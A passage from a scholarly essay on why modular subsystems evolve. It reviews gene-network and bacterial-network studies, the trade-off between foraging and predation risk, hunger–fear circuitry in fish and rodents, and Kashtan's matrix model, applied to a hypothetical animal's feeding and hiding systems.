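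An animal that sometimes feeds and sometimes hides has to produce both responses with the same genome. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner simulated a similar problem in networks of ten genes that switch one another on and off until they settle into a stable pattern. They evolved 200 populations of 100 networks each. For the first 500 generations, selection favoured networks that could settle into one particular pattern. For the next 1,500, it favoured networks that could also settle into a second pattern when they started from different conditions. Five of the genes had to be in the same state in both patterns, and the other five had to differ between them.

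Modularity rose in most of the populations. In the illustrated example, the best network's normalised modularity went from −0.1 to 0.7. This score is not comparable with Kashtan and Alon's because the maximum used to normalise it came from the most modular of 1,000 random networks. The increase lasted at least 10,000 generations while selection still favoured both patterns. Adding a third pattern increased modularity further.

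Their explanation is interference between genes. If a gene that has to switch influences one that has to stay the same, it may switch that gene too, so selection removes the connection. The controls support this explanation, since modularity did not increase when selection continued to favour only the first pattern, or when all ten genes had to differ between the two patterns.

*On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* (Espinosa-Soto, 2018) contrasts this explanation with the idea that sparse connections alone produce modules. In the earlier controls, the mutation rule kept the networks sparse, with two or three regulators per gene. Modularity still did not rise without selection for a second pattern, so sparseness was not enough, at least in this model.

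The modules in these simulations lasted after a single change of goal, without the repeated changes that Kashtan and Alon needed, but they do not match the subsystems that Kidd describes. If the first pattern represents feeding and the second represents hiding, one module contains the genes that stay in the same state for both, and the other contains the genes that switch. The switching module takes part in both behaviours, so neither has its own subsystem, and damage to that module could harm both.

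*Why don't the modules dominate* (2018) points out that the simulations also left out recombination, the mixing of genes from two parents. This is a large omission because most animals reproduce sexually. Later researchers added recombination to the model.

### Growth by copying

Cells sometimes duplicate a gene by accident. At first, the protein made from the copy binds to all the partners of the original, but later mutations remove some of these links and create others. Solé and Valverde (2007), in *Spontaneous emergence of modularity in cellular networks*, argue that this process is enough to produce modules without selection for them. Sole and Fernandez (2003) had already raised the possibility in *Modularity "for free" in genome architecture?*.

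Copying creates clusters because a protein and its duplicate share partners. If protein A binds to B, C and D, so does its copy, and these five proteins have more links among themselves than expected by chance. Repeated copying enlarges such groups.

A network that grew only by copying would become very dense, so the loss of links is essential. Suppose that each copied link disappears with probability δ and that each copy gains α new links on average. If the average protein has K links, a new one arrives with K(1 − δ) + α. Every link has two ends, so the average stays constant only if each new protein adds K/2 links. Setting the two equal gives

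K = 2α / (2δ − 1)

which is the formula that *Evolving complexity* (2019) gives for a very large network. If δ is 0.75 and α is 0.5, the average protein ends up with two links. The average settles down only if copies lose more than half of their links.

*Evolving complexity* concludes that modules alone are not a sign of selection, which is a fair warning about any study that measures only wiring. The growth model explains clusters with no evident function, like those in *In Search of the Biological Significance of Modular Structures in Protein Networks*, better than it explains subsystems with distinct jobs.

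Another objection to the neutral growth models, made in *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems*, is that growth might create modules but cannot explain why they survive when better non-modular designs exist. The paper adds that the bacterium *E. coli* acquired most of its transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off, from other organisms rather than by duplicating its own genes.

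Copying part of a network could still give selection new material to act on. *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?* describes simulated networks that grew by occasionally replicating part of their architecture. Each replication temporarily made the network perform worse, though small networks recovered quickly. The new modules did much the same job as the old ones, but the paper suggests that in nature they might take on new tasks. For example, a copied feeding circuit might come to control hiding, provided that the animal's lineage survived the temporary drop in performance.

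A simulation with constant selection for two responses comes closest to the division that Kidd expects. Soyer (2007), in *Emergence and maintenance of functional modules in signaling pathways*, began with a cell in which a single receptor connected two signals to two effectors, the proteins that carry out the response. Selection favoured a separate response to each signal throughout, and the populations readily evolved two sub-pathways, one for each signal. If one signal were the smell of food and the other the smell of a predator, these would be rudimentary feeding and hiding subsystems.

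The sub-pathways lasted only while mutations rarely created new interactions between existing proteins. When such mutations are common, the population can drift towards tangled pathways that work just as well. A fitness penalty for each connection would presumably slow this drift, since it would penalise the tangled pathways more.

### The evidence from bacteria

These simulations identify possible causes of modules but cannot establish which of them operated in nature. To investigate that, biologists have compared the metabolic networks of bacteria from different habitats. The nodes in these networks are chemicals in the cell, and two chemicals are linked if a reaction converts one into the other. If changing goals cause modularity, bacteria in variable habitats should have more modular networks.

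Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, studied 117 bacterial species and found that those from more variable habitats tended to have more modular metabolic networks. They ranked six kinds of habitat by variability, from the inside of a host (least variable) to soil (most variable). The correlation between habitat rank and normalised modularity was 0.63.

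A comparison of two related bacteria suggests how a constant environment could merge modules. *E. coli* moves between its host and the outside world, and it makes a chemical called AICAR in both its histidine pathway and its purine pathway. It needs both routes because its surroundings may supply histidine or purines, and it can then shut down the pathway for whichever is supplied. *Buchnera* lives inside aphids and makes histidine for them all the time, so its purine pathway can rely on the AICAR from its histidine pathway, and the two have partly fused.

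Bacteria in variable habitats also tend to have larger networks, and the estimated strength of the main result depends heavily on how one corrects for size. When the researchers removed the effect of size statistically, the correlation fell to 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the remaining variation. When they instead reduced every network to 60 chemicals, the correlation stayed at 0.59.

The sample was also uneven, with only 12 of the 117 species in the specialised, aquatic or soil-dwelling groups. The trend therefore comes mostly from comparing bacteria confined to a host with bacteria that can live in several places. Confined bacteria tend to lose genes they no longer need, and that loss could alter their networks in ways largely unrelated to how often their goals change.

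Kreimer, Borenstein and colleagues (2008), in *The evolution of modularity in bacterial metabolic networks*, extended the comparison to more than 300 species and also linked modularity to habitat. They found that modularity was correlated with horizontal gene transfer too, in which bacteria acquire genes from organisms other than their parents. Bacteria in variable habitats acquire more genes this way, so gene transfer could account for some of the apparent effect of habitat.

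The most serious challenge came from Takemoto (2013), in *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*. He re-examined 115 of the species with a newer database of metabolic reactions and found a correlation of −0.03 between habitat variability and modularity. The same methods gave a correlation of 0.31 with an older database, so they are unlikely to have missed a relationship in the newer data. The correlation between modularity and gene transfer also fell, from 0.41 in the older data to a statistically insignificant 0.15.

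Takemoto suggests that gaps in the older data created the pattern. The typical network had about 50% more chemicals in the newer database. For bacteria in the most constant habitats, the additions were more often new chemicals and whole new pathways, while for the others they were more often links between chemicals already in the network, which tended to make it less modular. He presents this explanation as partly speculative, but the correlation disappeared whether or not it is right.

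In a larger set of 383 species, he found slightly less modular networks in bacteria that need oxygen and in those that live in extreme heat. He does not rule out an effect of habitat, because six ranks may be too crude a measure of how much a bacterium's surroundings change. His data date from May 2011, so researchers could repeat the comparison with fuller databases and better records of habitat.

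Even a strong correlation between habitat and modularity would not establish the cause. *Convergent evolution of modularity in metabolic networks through different community structures* points out that causation might run the other way, if modular bacteria are better able to colonise varied habitats. Takemoto reports that this paper found no such correlation either, although it covered a wider range of organisms.

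Espinosa-Soto and Wagner point out that their explanation also fits the bacterial data, since bacteria in changing surroundings switch between several patterns of gene activity. *Environmental versatility promotes modularity in genome-scale metabolic networks* considers whether modules might benefit an organism directly, by helping it perform particular tasks, as well as by speeding up its evolution. The bacterial evidence is therefore weak support for changing goals as the cause of modules, and it would be ambiguous even if the original correlation had held.

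### Which causes can act together

Most of these causes are compatible. Clune and colleagues suggest that connection costs could produce the first modules, which selection for quick adaptation could then strengthen. This would solve a problem for the theory of changing goals, since modules can't speed up adaptation until a population has some. Friedlander and colleagues expect multiplicative mutations to widen the range of conditions under which changing goals work. *The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* cites a more general view that modularity needs both a mutational process that favours it and selection that reinforces it.

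The explanations predict different outcomes when the goal stops changing. If changing goals maintain the modules, the modules should decay, as they did in Kashtan and Alon's circuits. If connection costs or multiplying mutations maintain them, they should persist as long as the task has separate parts. If the need for several responses maintains them, they should persist as long as the animal has that need. Growth by copying instead predicts that modules consist largely of duplicated genes and their shared partners, whatever jobs those genes do.

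For Kidd's animal, the most useful study would compare populations that always live with predators with related populations whose predators disappear for many generations and then return. A predator-free population would be less informative because it has no use for hiding and might lose the behaviour. If Kidd is right about intermittent predation, feeding and hiding should be more separate where predators come and go. If they are equally separate under constant predation, one of the other causes is probably enough to explain the separation.

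Researchers could try this in simulation first. Soyer has already evolved separate pathways under constant selection for two responses. The next step would be to remove one of the signals for long stretches and see whether the pathways become more or less separate.

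## The case that eating and avoiding predators need shared machinery

The causes discussed so far would produce separate systems for feeding and hiding only to the extent that these are separate problems. Behavioural ecologists have good evidence that the two are closely linked. Most ways of getting food carry some danger, and most ways of staying safe leave an animal with less food. An animal that has to consider both food and safety in nearly every decision might do better with one system that weighs them together than with two that take turns controlling its behaviour.

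### Food and danger in the same decision

Lima and Dill (1990), in *Behavioral decisions made under the risk of predation*, reviewed how animals respond to changes in danger during their own lifetimes. They divide the risk of being killed into three parts, which combine as

P = 1 − exp(−αdT)

Here α is how often the animal encounters predators, d is the chance that an encounter kills it, and T is how long it is exposed. Feeding can raise all three. Moving around in search of food brings the animal into contact with more predators, lowering its head to eat makes it slower to notice an attack, and staying out longer to feed increases its exposure time.

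One experiment in the review gave ant colonies a choice between two sugar solutions. The ants normally preferred the richer one. When the experimenters put a larger, predatory ant beside it, the colonies' choice depended on how much food they would lose by feeding from the safe one. If the safe solution was nearly as rich, they switched to it and foraged faster to keep up their intake. If it was much weaker, they returned to the richer solution despite some deaths.

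Even fleeing involves a similar calculation, because an animal that runs from every predator it sees wastes energy and feeding time. Gray squirrels let a remote-controlled predator come closer before fleeing when they were near a tree and could reach safety quickly.

Lima and Dill conclude that a feeding animal's options lie on a continuum. At one end it eats as much as possible regardless of danger, and at the other it minimises danger regardless of food. The best behaviour is somewhere in between. Kidd, by contrast, supposes that his animal cannot feed and hide at once, which seems to leave it only two options.

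### Gilliam's rule

Gilliam (1982), in *Habitat Use and Competitive Bottlenecks in Size-structured Fish Populations*, derived an exact rule for this trade-off. A growing young animal should choose the habitat or behaviour with the lowest ratio of death rate to growth rate, written μ/g. If it grows g units per day, growing one unit takes 1/g days. At a daily death rate of μ, its risk of dying per unit of growth is therefore μ/g. Minimizing this risk at every size gives the animal its best chance of surviving to adulthood.

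The rule assumes a constant environment, continuous reproduction and a roughly stable population size. Adults should accept less danger for the same extra growth than the rule prescribes, because an adult that survives can already breed.

Gilliam's main example was the bluegill sunfish. In some Michigan lakes, small bluegills stay among water plants although they would usually grow faster on the plankton in open water. Gilliam and his colleagues had found in experiments that small bluegills use the plants more when a predator is present, while fish too large for the predator to eat do not.

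The following numbers are only an illustration. An animal has to grow by 20 units and can live in one of three places.

| Place | Growth per day | Risk of death per day | Days to grow 20 units | Summed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 4 | 0.04 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Patch B | 2 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Refuge | 0.2 | 0.005 | 100 | 0.5 |

Summing the daily risks slightly overstates the chance of dying, which is about 18% in patch A, 10% in patch B and 39% in the refuge. The refuge has the lowest daily risk, but an animal that grows up there is the most likely to die because it has to stay for so long.

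A subsystem that responds only to growth would send the animal to patch A, and one that responds only to danger would send it to the refuge. Neither would send it to patch B, the best option. If the subsystems take turns, so that the animal spends half its days in patch A and half in the refuge, it grows by an average of 2.1 units a day at an average daily risk of 0.0225. The summed risk of growing by 20 units is then about 0.21, which is twice the risk in patch B and slightly higher than the risk of staying in patch A throughout.

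This is a serious problem for any design in which a feeding subsystem and a hiding subsystem simply alternate. But an animal can't decide by this rule alone. *Analysis of habitat-selection rules using an individual-based model* left it out of a comparison of rules for simulated fish because it gives nonsensical results wherever a fish would lose weight. Growth is then negative, so the ratio is negative too, and a fish following the rule would go to a place where it starves.

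### How separate evaluators can reach the same answer

An animal could still choose patch B without a single system that handles both food and danger. Suppose one evaluator scores each place for growth, another scores it for danger, and neither uses the other's scores. The animal then needs arbitration, a process that determines which subsystem controls behaviour or how their outputs are combined. If arbitration subtracts 200 times the danger score from the growth score, patch A gets −4, patch B gets 0 and the refuge gets −0.8. The animal goes to patch B, although only arbitration used both kinds of information. A choice that takes both food and danger into account therefore doesn't prove that the animal uses shared machinery for them.

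Each evaluator has to supply a score for every option, and the arbitration has to do more than switch between evaluators. If each evaluator supplied only its highest-scoring place, the only choices would be patch A and the refuge, so patch B could never be chosen.

The weight given to danger also matters. In this example, any weight between about 67 and 360 selects patch B, but a fixed weight can fail when conditions change. If all three places become six times as dangerous, patch B is still the best place to grow, because every ratio of risk to growth rises by the same factor. But with the weight still at 200, the animal would move to the refuge. It could avoid this mistake by dividing the danger score by the growth score instead of subtracting, as in Gilliam's rule. Separate evaluators can therefore make the best choice, but they rely heavily on a part of the brain that serves both drives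 to combine their scores.

Some of the dispute comes from an ambiguity in the idea of a "common currency". John McNamara and Alasdair Houston wrote in 1986 that anyone explaining behaviour by its evolutionary advantage needs a common currency for comparing the costs and benefits of different actions. The philosopher David Spurrett notes how similar this argument looks to Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover's claim that resources must be represented on a single dimension. But a biologist can convert food and danger into expected offspring to work out which behaviour is best without assuming that the animal's brain does the same.

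Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, stress that selection favours behavioural rules according to the reproductive success they produce. If a shared system and a pair of evaluators with good arbitration always made the same choices and used the same resources, selection would not favour either. The ecological evidence shows what the machinery has to achieve, but not whether it must be shared or separate.

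The brain might also use a real common currency. Cabanac (1992), in *Pleasure: the common currency*, proposed that animals rank competing needs, such as warmth, food and water, by the pleasure each action brings. Even this would be compatible with separate evaluators, since each could contribute to an action's expected pleasure and a shared process could compare the totals.

A better objection to full separation is that both evaluators would depend on the same eyes and limited attention. Lima and Dill describe an experiment in which young Atlantic salmon saw a model trout for 30 seconds. For up to two hours afterwards, the salmon attacked less of the food that drifted past and attacked inedible objects more often. The experimenters suggested that the fish could not examine food and watch for predators at the same time. If so, activity in a hiding subsystem would make the feeding subsystem's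 information worse before arbitration began.

Real animals may not calculate ratios. Lima and Dill suspect that animals handle uncertain danger with simple rules, such as assuming that an attack is likely until experience suggests otherwise. Such a rule could belong to a separate hiding subsystem and might outlast the predators that made it useful.

### When danger comes and goes

In the patch example, the danger in each place is the same every day. Taking turns is much more effective when danger is intermittent, as Kidd describes. Suppose that all the danger in patch A comes from a predator that the animal can smell and that visits one day in four. The daily risk in patch A is then 0.16 when the predator is there and zero otherwise. An animal that feeds in patch A on safe days and stays in the refuge on dangerous ones grows by about 3 units a day. It reaches 20 units in less than a week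 at a summed risk of about 0.008, less than a tenth of the risk of living in patch B.

A feeding subsystem and a hiding subsystem with a simple switch between them can work very well if predators come and go and the animal can tell when they are there. This may be the best argument for Kidd's requirement that predation be intermittent. When danger is constant or hard to detect, the animal needs a compromise between feeding and hiding, which a simple switch can't provide.

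The switch may still need information about food. *Temporal variation in danger drives antipredator behavior* (Lima and Bednekoff, 1999) proposed the risk allocation hypothesis, that an animal's response to danger depends on both the present level of danger and how it varies over time. Suppose an animal needs six hours of feeding a day. If predators are around for two hours, it can hide for both and eat later. If they are around for 20 hours, only four safe hours remain, so it has to feed for at least two hours in their presence. It should therefore respond less strongly to the same predator in the second case than in the first.

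The hypothesis also predicts that as safe periods become rarer, prey will feed more intensively in both safe and dangerous periods. An animal that hid whenever it detected a predator, regardless of how much it had eaten, would not behave like this. Luttbeg (2015) examined the prediction with computer models in *Re-examining the causes and meaning of the risk allocation hypothesis*.

According to *The paradox of risk allocation* (Ferrari, Sih and Chivers, 2009), many studies had shown that prey feed less when danger is high, but until recently few had examined how the danger varied over time. One test on tadpoles went against the risk allocation hypothesis. The tadpoles responded strongly to predators, but those that were at risk more of the time did not feed more in either high-risk or low-risk periods.

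We would expect this from a hiding subsystem that responds only to present danger. However, the tadpoles may not have needed to feed under threat because they had enough time to eat during the safe periods. *A reassessment of the predation risk allocation hypothesis* suggests another possibility, that cognitive limits may prevent animals from responding in the best way to changes in danger. Tracking how danger has varied is harder than detecting a predator, and some animals may only be able to detect the predator.

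### Hunger and danger in the zebrafish brain

Different designs can produce the same behaviour, so researchers have to look inside the brain to tell them apart. If an animal had fully separate evaluators, hunger should make food count for more in its decisions without changing how it perceives a possible threat.

Filosa, Barker and colleagues (2016), in *Feeding State Modulates Behavioral Choice and Processing of Prey Stimuli*, found that hunger changes this perception in young zebrafish. Zebrafish larvae use up their yolk by about six days after fertilisation and then have to find food. The team fed one group from that age and left another unfed. A day later, it showed both groups black circles of various sizes moving beneath them. Larvae generally approach small circles as if they were prey and flee from large ones as if they were predators. The hungry larvae pursued small circles more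 often than the fed ones and were less likely to flee from circles of intermediate size.

The team traced part of the effect to the hormonal system that controls the stress hormone cortisol and regulates defensive behaviour. Hungry larvae had much less cortisol than fed ones. Mutant larvae with a permanently overactive stress system behaved as if fed, even when starving.

Serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, was also involved. The neurons that release it were more active in hungry larvae. Fluoxetine, a drug that strengthens serotonin signals, made fed larvae behave like hungry ones. Killing the serotonin neurons made hungry larvae respond to small circles much as fed ones did, but did not change the behaviour of fed larvae.

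The researchers then recorded activity in the tectum, the main visual centre of the fish's brain, which larvae need both to hunt and to avoid approaching objects. In hungry larvae, the responses of tectal neurons shifted towards small, prey-like circles. The researchers detected no such change in the nerve fibres that bring signals from the eyes. Hunger therefore seems to change how the tectum processes those signals.

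Some of this machinery is specialised. When the larvae were hungry, a small group of tectal neurons that probably promotes approach contained more cells tuned to small circles. Hunger had no detectable effect on another group that plays no part in the choice between approach and avoidance. But feeding and defence both use the tectum, and the stress system influences both. Signals about hunger and possible danger come together in the tectum while the fish is still sorting objects into things to chase and things to avoid.

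This counts against a design in which separate evaluators finish before arbitration begins, at least for ambiguous objects. The largest circles reliably made larvae flee, so zebrafish could still have a more independent escape circuit for unmistakable predators.

A follow-up, *The tectal melanocortin system modulates energy-dependent visual avoidance behavior in zebrafish*, found another way for appetite to influence the tectum. Melanocortins are chemical signals that help regulate appetite, and some tectal neurons have receptors for them. A drug that activates one of these receptors made larvae avoid prey-like objects more. The gene for agouti-related peptide (AgRP), which blocks melanocortin signals, was also more active in starved larvae. The best-known hunger neurons in mice are named after AgRP.

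### Hunger neurons and threat in mice

AgRP neurons are in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that regulates basic needs. They drive a mouse to eat when it lacks energy, so they look like a good candidate for the centre of a feeding subsystem. *Hunger-driven motivational state competition* (Burnett, Li and colleagues, 2016) used these neurons to investigate how hunger ranks against other drives. In behavioural tests, hunger could suppress thirst, fear, anxiety-like behaviour and interest in other mice, though often only when the mouse could get at food. Hunger's effect on fear therefore depends on whether taking the risk might bring a meal.

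Other experiments changed the activity of the hunger neurons directly. *AGRP neurons modulate fasting-induced anxiolytic effects* used two standard tests of anxiety, the open field and the elevated plus-maze, which measure how willing a mouse is to enter exposed places. Mice that had fasted for 24 hours were less anxious than mice that had fasted for 12 hours or eaten freely. Activating the AgRP neurons in fed mice also reduced anxiety, and inactivating them weakened the effect of fasting. The neurons therefore influence how mice respond to danger as well as their desire for food.

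*Neuropeptides at the crossroad of fear and hunger* proposes that the hunger neurons increase eating through connections within the hypothalamus, while parallel connections reduce fear by acting on the amygdala, a region that helps produce responses to threats. *NPY-mediated synaptic plasticity in the extended amygdala prioritizes feeding during starvation* also places part of the interaction between hunger and fear in and around the amygdala. That interaction involves neuropeptide Y, a chemical that the hunger neurons release and that researchers associate with both stronger hunger and lower anxiety.

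*Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling* tested mice in a situation closer to the one Kidd describes. Mice learned to leave a shelter and collect drops of a sweet, high-calorie drink at the far end of an arena. The experimenters then let half of them eat their fill. Then they added an artificial "monster" that charged noisily whenever a mouse crossed an invisible line, although the mouse could always collect the drink unharmed. The well-fed mice almost stopped collecting it, while the hungry mice kept collecting more than they did. According to the paper, hunger affects exploration by reducing dopamine signals in the tail of the striatum, an area that responds to potential threats.

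Signals about danger can also interrupt feeding. *Lateral hypothalamic glutamatergic inputs to VTA glutamatergic neurons* identified a pathway from the hypothalamus to the ventral tegmental area, a brain region better known for its role in reward. Releasing the chemical messenger glutamate from this pathway disrupted feeding in hungry mice. Neurons in the pathway also responded when the experimenters placed an anaesthetised rat, a natural predator of mice, near the animals. The result resembles the switch in Kidd's argument, since a signal about a predator can stop a hungry animal from eating.

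Some neurons that control feeding also take part in the response to threats. In *Hypothalamic POMC Neurons Gate the Fear‐Feeding Trade‐Off*, Miralpeix, Eraso‐Pichot and colleagues (2026) studied hypothalamic neurons that help match eating to the body's energy needs. They trained fasted mice to associate a signal with danger. Activating the neurons suppressed feeding during the learned threat, and this effect was linked to other neurons that release a stress hormone.

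In mice, separate populations of neurons respond to hunger and to predators, which fits Kidd's expectation better than the zebrafish tectum does. But the two populations share some of their targets, and their signals meet in several places, including the amygdala and the reward system, rather than at a single point of arbitration. The hunger neurons also affect fear so strongly that it is doubtful whether they belong to a separate module.

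### Rats facing a robot

In *Predation risk reweights reward preference through coordinated amygdala-prelimbic dynamics*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded from two parts of the brain while rats chose between food and safety. The rats left a nest to forage in an open arena, where they could go to a preferred reward location or a standard one. When a robotic predator threatened them, they shifted towards the safer option.

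Neurons in one part of the amygdala responded mainly to the robot. Neurons in the prelimbic cortex, at the front of the brain, carried information about the value of the reward, the presence of a threat and what the rat was doing. Before a rat made a safe choice, the amygdala neurons that responded to the threat were especially likely to fire in step with prelimbic neurons. After the robot attacked, more information flowed from the amygdala to the cortex than in the other direction.

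These recordings come closest to the design with separate evaluators and arbitration. The amygdala neurons provide a fairly specialised danger signal, and the prelimbic cortex handles both reward and threat, which come together there before the rat chooses. But the recordings support only half of the design, because neither region dealt with food alone. They also show only which neurons were active, so we can't tell which ones the rats needed. If silencing the amygdala neurons made rats ignore the robot but didn't change their preference between the two rewards, that would be good evidence of a separate subsystem for danger.

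## Whether separate subsystems are easier for a local search to reach

Kidd expects separate subsystems where small changes reach them more easily than a combined circuit. Brain recordings can show how an animal divides the work of feeding and defence, but not how evolution arrived at that division. The model that Kashtan and colleagues published in 2009 is a good place to start because its exact solution gives both where a local search ends up and how long it takes to get there.

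### A model with an exact solution

An organism in the model receives one list of numbers and turns it into another. The lists are abstract, but for Kidd's animal the inputs could be the smell of food and the smell of a predator, and the outputs could be the effort it puts into feeding and into hiding. Each number measures a departure from the average, so it can be negative. Four connection strengths determine the outputs:

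feeding = a₁₁ × (food smell) + a₁₂ × (predator smell)

hiding = a₂₁ × (food smell) + a₂₂ × (predator smell)

The four strengths form a 2 × 2 matrix, A. The design is modular if a₁₂ and a₂₁ are zero, because feeding then depends only on the smell of food and hiding only on the smell of the predator. The simplest modular design is the identity matrix, whose rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

A goal consists of one or more inputs and the outputs they should produce. Fitness is accuracy minus a small cost for the connections:

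F = F₀ − (squared error of the outputs) − ε × (sum of the squared strengths)

F₀ is the fitness of a perfect response that incurs no connection penalty. ε is small because a correct response matters much more to an organism than saving on connections. Evolution climbs the gradient, so each strength changes in proportion to how much a small increase in it would raise fitness. Genetic algorithms with more realistic mutation and selection gave similar results.

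Under goal 1, the smells of food and the predator are both strong and the animal should respond strongly to both, so the input (1, 1) should produce (1, 1). Under goal 2, the food smell is strong and the predator smell is fainter than usual, so the input (1, −1) should produce (1, −1), with more feeding and less hiding than average.

If goal 1 never changes, the first row of the matrix has to satisfy a₁₁ + a₁₂ = 1. The rows (1, 0) and (½, ½) both do, but the squares of their entries add up to 1 for the first and ½ for the second. The same is true of the hiding row, so the best design has all four strengths at about ½ and a penalty of ε, half that of the identity matrix. Both smells then drive both responses, which does no harm as long as the smells always come together.

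Hill climbing approaches this design in two stages. The sum a₁₁ + a₁₂ approaches 1 at a rate of 2(2 + ε), while the difference between the two strengths shrinks at a rate of only 2ε. The reciprocal of each rate is its time constant, the time the remaining gap takes to fall to about 37% of its size. With ε at 0.01, the time constant is about 0.25 for the sum and 50 for the difference. The animal therefore soon responds correctly but takes much longer to reach the most efficient way of doing so.

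This design fails under goal 2. The two smells cancel, so the input (1, −1) produces (0, 0) and the animal ignores the food. Goal 2 requires a₁₁ − a₁₂ = 1, and the only row that satisfies both equations is (1, 0). If the goals alternate rapidly and take equal shares of the time, the average squared error in feeding is

½[(a₁₁ + a₁₂ − 1)² + (a₁₁ − a₁₂ − 1)²] = (a₁₁ − 1)² + a₁₂²

Any link from the smell of the predator to feeding now makes the response less accurate. Both strengths move towards their modular values at a rate of 2(1 + ε), which is close to 2, so the time constant is about 0.5, compared with 50 for the slow stage under goal 1 alone.

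The reason is clearer on a graph with a₁₁ on the horizontal axis and a₁₂ on the vertical axis. The rows that satisfy goal 1 form a line sloping down through (1, 0), and those that satisfy goal 2 form a line sloping up through the same point. If the feeding row starts at (−0.2, 0.6), under goal 1 it moves quickly to the nearest point on the first line, (0.1, 0.9). If goal 1 continued, the row would then move slowly along that line towards (½, ½), because movement along the line hardly affects fitness under goal 1. If goal 2 replaces goal 1, the row moves towards the nearest point on the second line, (1, 0), where the lines cross. This is also movement along the first line, but it strongly affects fitness under goal 2.

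### What alternation adds

In this model, averaging fitness over two rapidly alternating goals gives the same equations as scoring every design on both goals together. A lineage in which every animal met both situations during its life would therefore evolve the same separate connections just as quickly. Kidd asked whether specialised parts arise only when problems come one after another. In this model they can arise without that sequence, as long as the animal meets the two smells in different combinations.

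Kashtan and colleagues consider this a limitation of their model, because nonlinear systems generally cannot satisfy such varying goals at the same time. In the 2005 circuits, for instance, the AND goal and the OR goal required different outputs for the same inputs. The two goals in the matrix example never conflict because each concerns a different input.

The goals can also take unequal shares of the time. The same equations give these results for the feeding row when ε is 0.01 and switching is rapid.

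| Share of time under goal 2 | a₁₁ | a₁₂ | Longest time constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 0.58 | 0.41 | 42 |
| 1% | 0.83 | 0.16 | 17 |
| 10% | 0.97 | 0.02 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.5 |

If the smell of a predator accompanied the smell of food 90% of the time, the other 10% would be enough to separate the two responses almost completely. If the predator's smell were absent only 1% of the time, the separation would be partial, because the rare mistakes would do little more harm than the extra wiring. This is a reason for Kidd to require intermittent predation, though a different one from succession in time. Confusing danger with food harms an animal only if the danger is sometimes absent.

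Alternation has an effect of its own when the goals need slightly different modules. Suppose goal 1 requires a feeding response of 1 to a given food smell, and goal 2 requires 1.1. Very fast switching leaves the response at about 1.05, which is wrong for both goals. If each goal lasts long enough for the response to move from one value to the other, the organism adapts almost perfectly after each switch. But each goal must also end before the organism has drifted far towards the mixed design, which means well within 50 time units when ε is 0.01. Kashtan and colleagues found that alternation sped up evolution over a wide range of switching times between these limits, and they consider this case closer to their earlier simulations than the one with identical modules.

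An animal might face a new kind of predator that smells the same as the old one but requires a faster escape. Evolution would then have to readjust the connections that control hiding each time the predator changed.

### When the goals do not line up

A larger matrix shows how much information the search needs. Suppose the animal also sees the colour of ripe fruit, which always varies with the smell of food. Its inputs are (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1), where the middle entry is the smell of the predator. The feeding row with the smallest weights that gives the right response to both is (½, 0, ½). Feeding no longer depends on the predator, but it still combines colour with the smell of food, because the goals do not distinguish them. Kashtan and colleagues prove that the blocks in the evolved matrix match the correlations between the goals' inputs and outputs.

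A goal with k independent input–output pairs generally leaves N − k slow directions for each row of an N × N matrix. Alternating goals remove all of these only if together they supply at least N independent pairs. They must also have a common solution, which random goals may lack. Two random lines almost never cross in three dimensions, although they almost always do in a plane. When Kashtan's group alternated random goals in a three-dimensional version of the model, the matrix stayed near the point where the solution lines came closest, which was a poor solution to both goals.

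Even a common solution may not be modular. Kidd's animal has to stop feeding to hide, and the model can represent this if both smells start from zero. When there is food but no predator, the input (1, 0) should produce (1, 0). When both are present, the animal should hide and stop eating, so the input (1, 1) should produce (0, 1). Only the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1) meets both requirements. In this matrix, the smell of the predator suppresses feeding as strongly as it drives hiding.

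If the two situations alternate rapidly, hill climbing approaches this matrix with a time constant of about 2.5, far shorter than 50. A quick search therefore need not lead to a modular design, as Kashtan and colleagues acknowledge for goals whose solution lines cross away from the axes. One could still treat the suppressing connection as a simple form of arbitration, with feeding and hiding otherwise separate. The model's result is then roughly what Kidd expects, though the connection arises from the conflict between the two needs.

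### Easier to reach, or the only design that works

The modular matrix is less fit than the mixed one whenever either goal applies on its own. In the two-dimensional example, the fitness penalty for its connections is 2ε instead of ε. In a three-dimensional example from the paper, the penalty is 5ε, against 3.7ε for the best design under a single goal. The best design for one goal already has the smallest penalty of any design that meets it, so a second requirement cannot lower the penalty. If the goals stop varying, the matrix returns to the mixed design along the slow line, over a time of order 1/ε.

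This penalty arises only if the cost depends on the size of the connections. A cost on their number would favour the row (1, 0) over (½, ½) even under a fixed goal, in line with the connection-cost experiments. A cost on absolute size would be the same for both rows, because each adds up to 1. Kashtan's group report similar conclusions with a cost on absolute size and with some costs that level off for strong connections, but these conclusions would not extend to a cost on the number of connections.

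Penalizing the number of connections creates a different problem under goal 1, because the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same penalty and accuracy. Both rows of the matrix could therefore end up as (1, 0), so that the smell of food controlled hiding as well as feeding. The wiring would be sparse, but both responses would fail if the animal lost its sense of that smell. The sparse rows might also be hard to find by hill climbing. Reducing one strength from 0.5 to 0.4 doesn't lower the penalty, because the number of connections stays the same, and deleting the connection halves the response unless the other strength doubles at the same time.

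The larger problem for Kidd is that the model does not compare a workable design that is easy to reach with one that is hard to reach. The modular matrix evolves under goals 1 and 2 because no other matrix satisfies both. Fitness also forms a single smooth hill for any mixture of goals, so hill climbing always reaches the best design eventually. To support Kidd's claim, the model would have to include a combined circuit that works better than separate subsystems but can be reached only through a series of worse designs.

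Speed also means something different here. Under goal 1 alone, the animal responds correctly almost from the beginning, and the slow stage only saves a little wiring. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 makes that stage ten times longer. Kashtan and colleagues treat this as making the goal harder, but the animal's task is the same and only the pressure to economise has weakened. The model explains how changing goals can remove a flat direction in the search, but it explains much less about how evolution first finds a working circuit.

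### Faster evolution on harder goals

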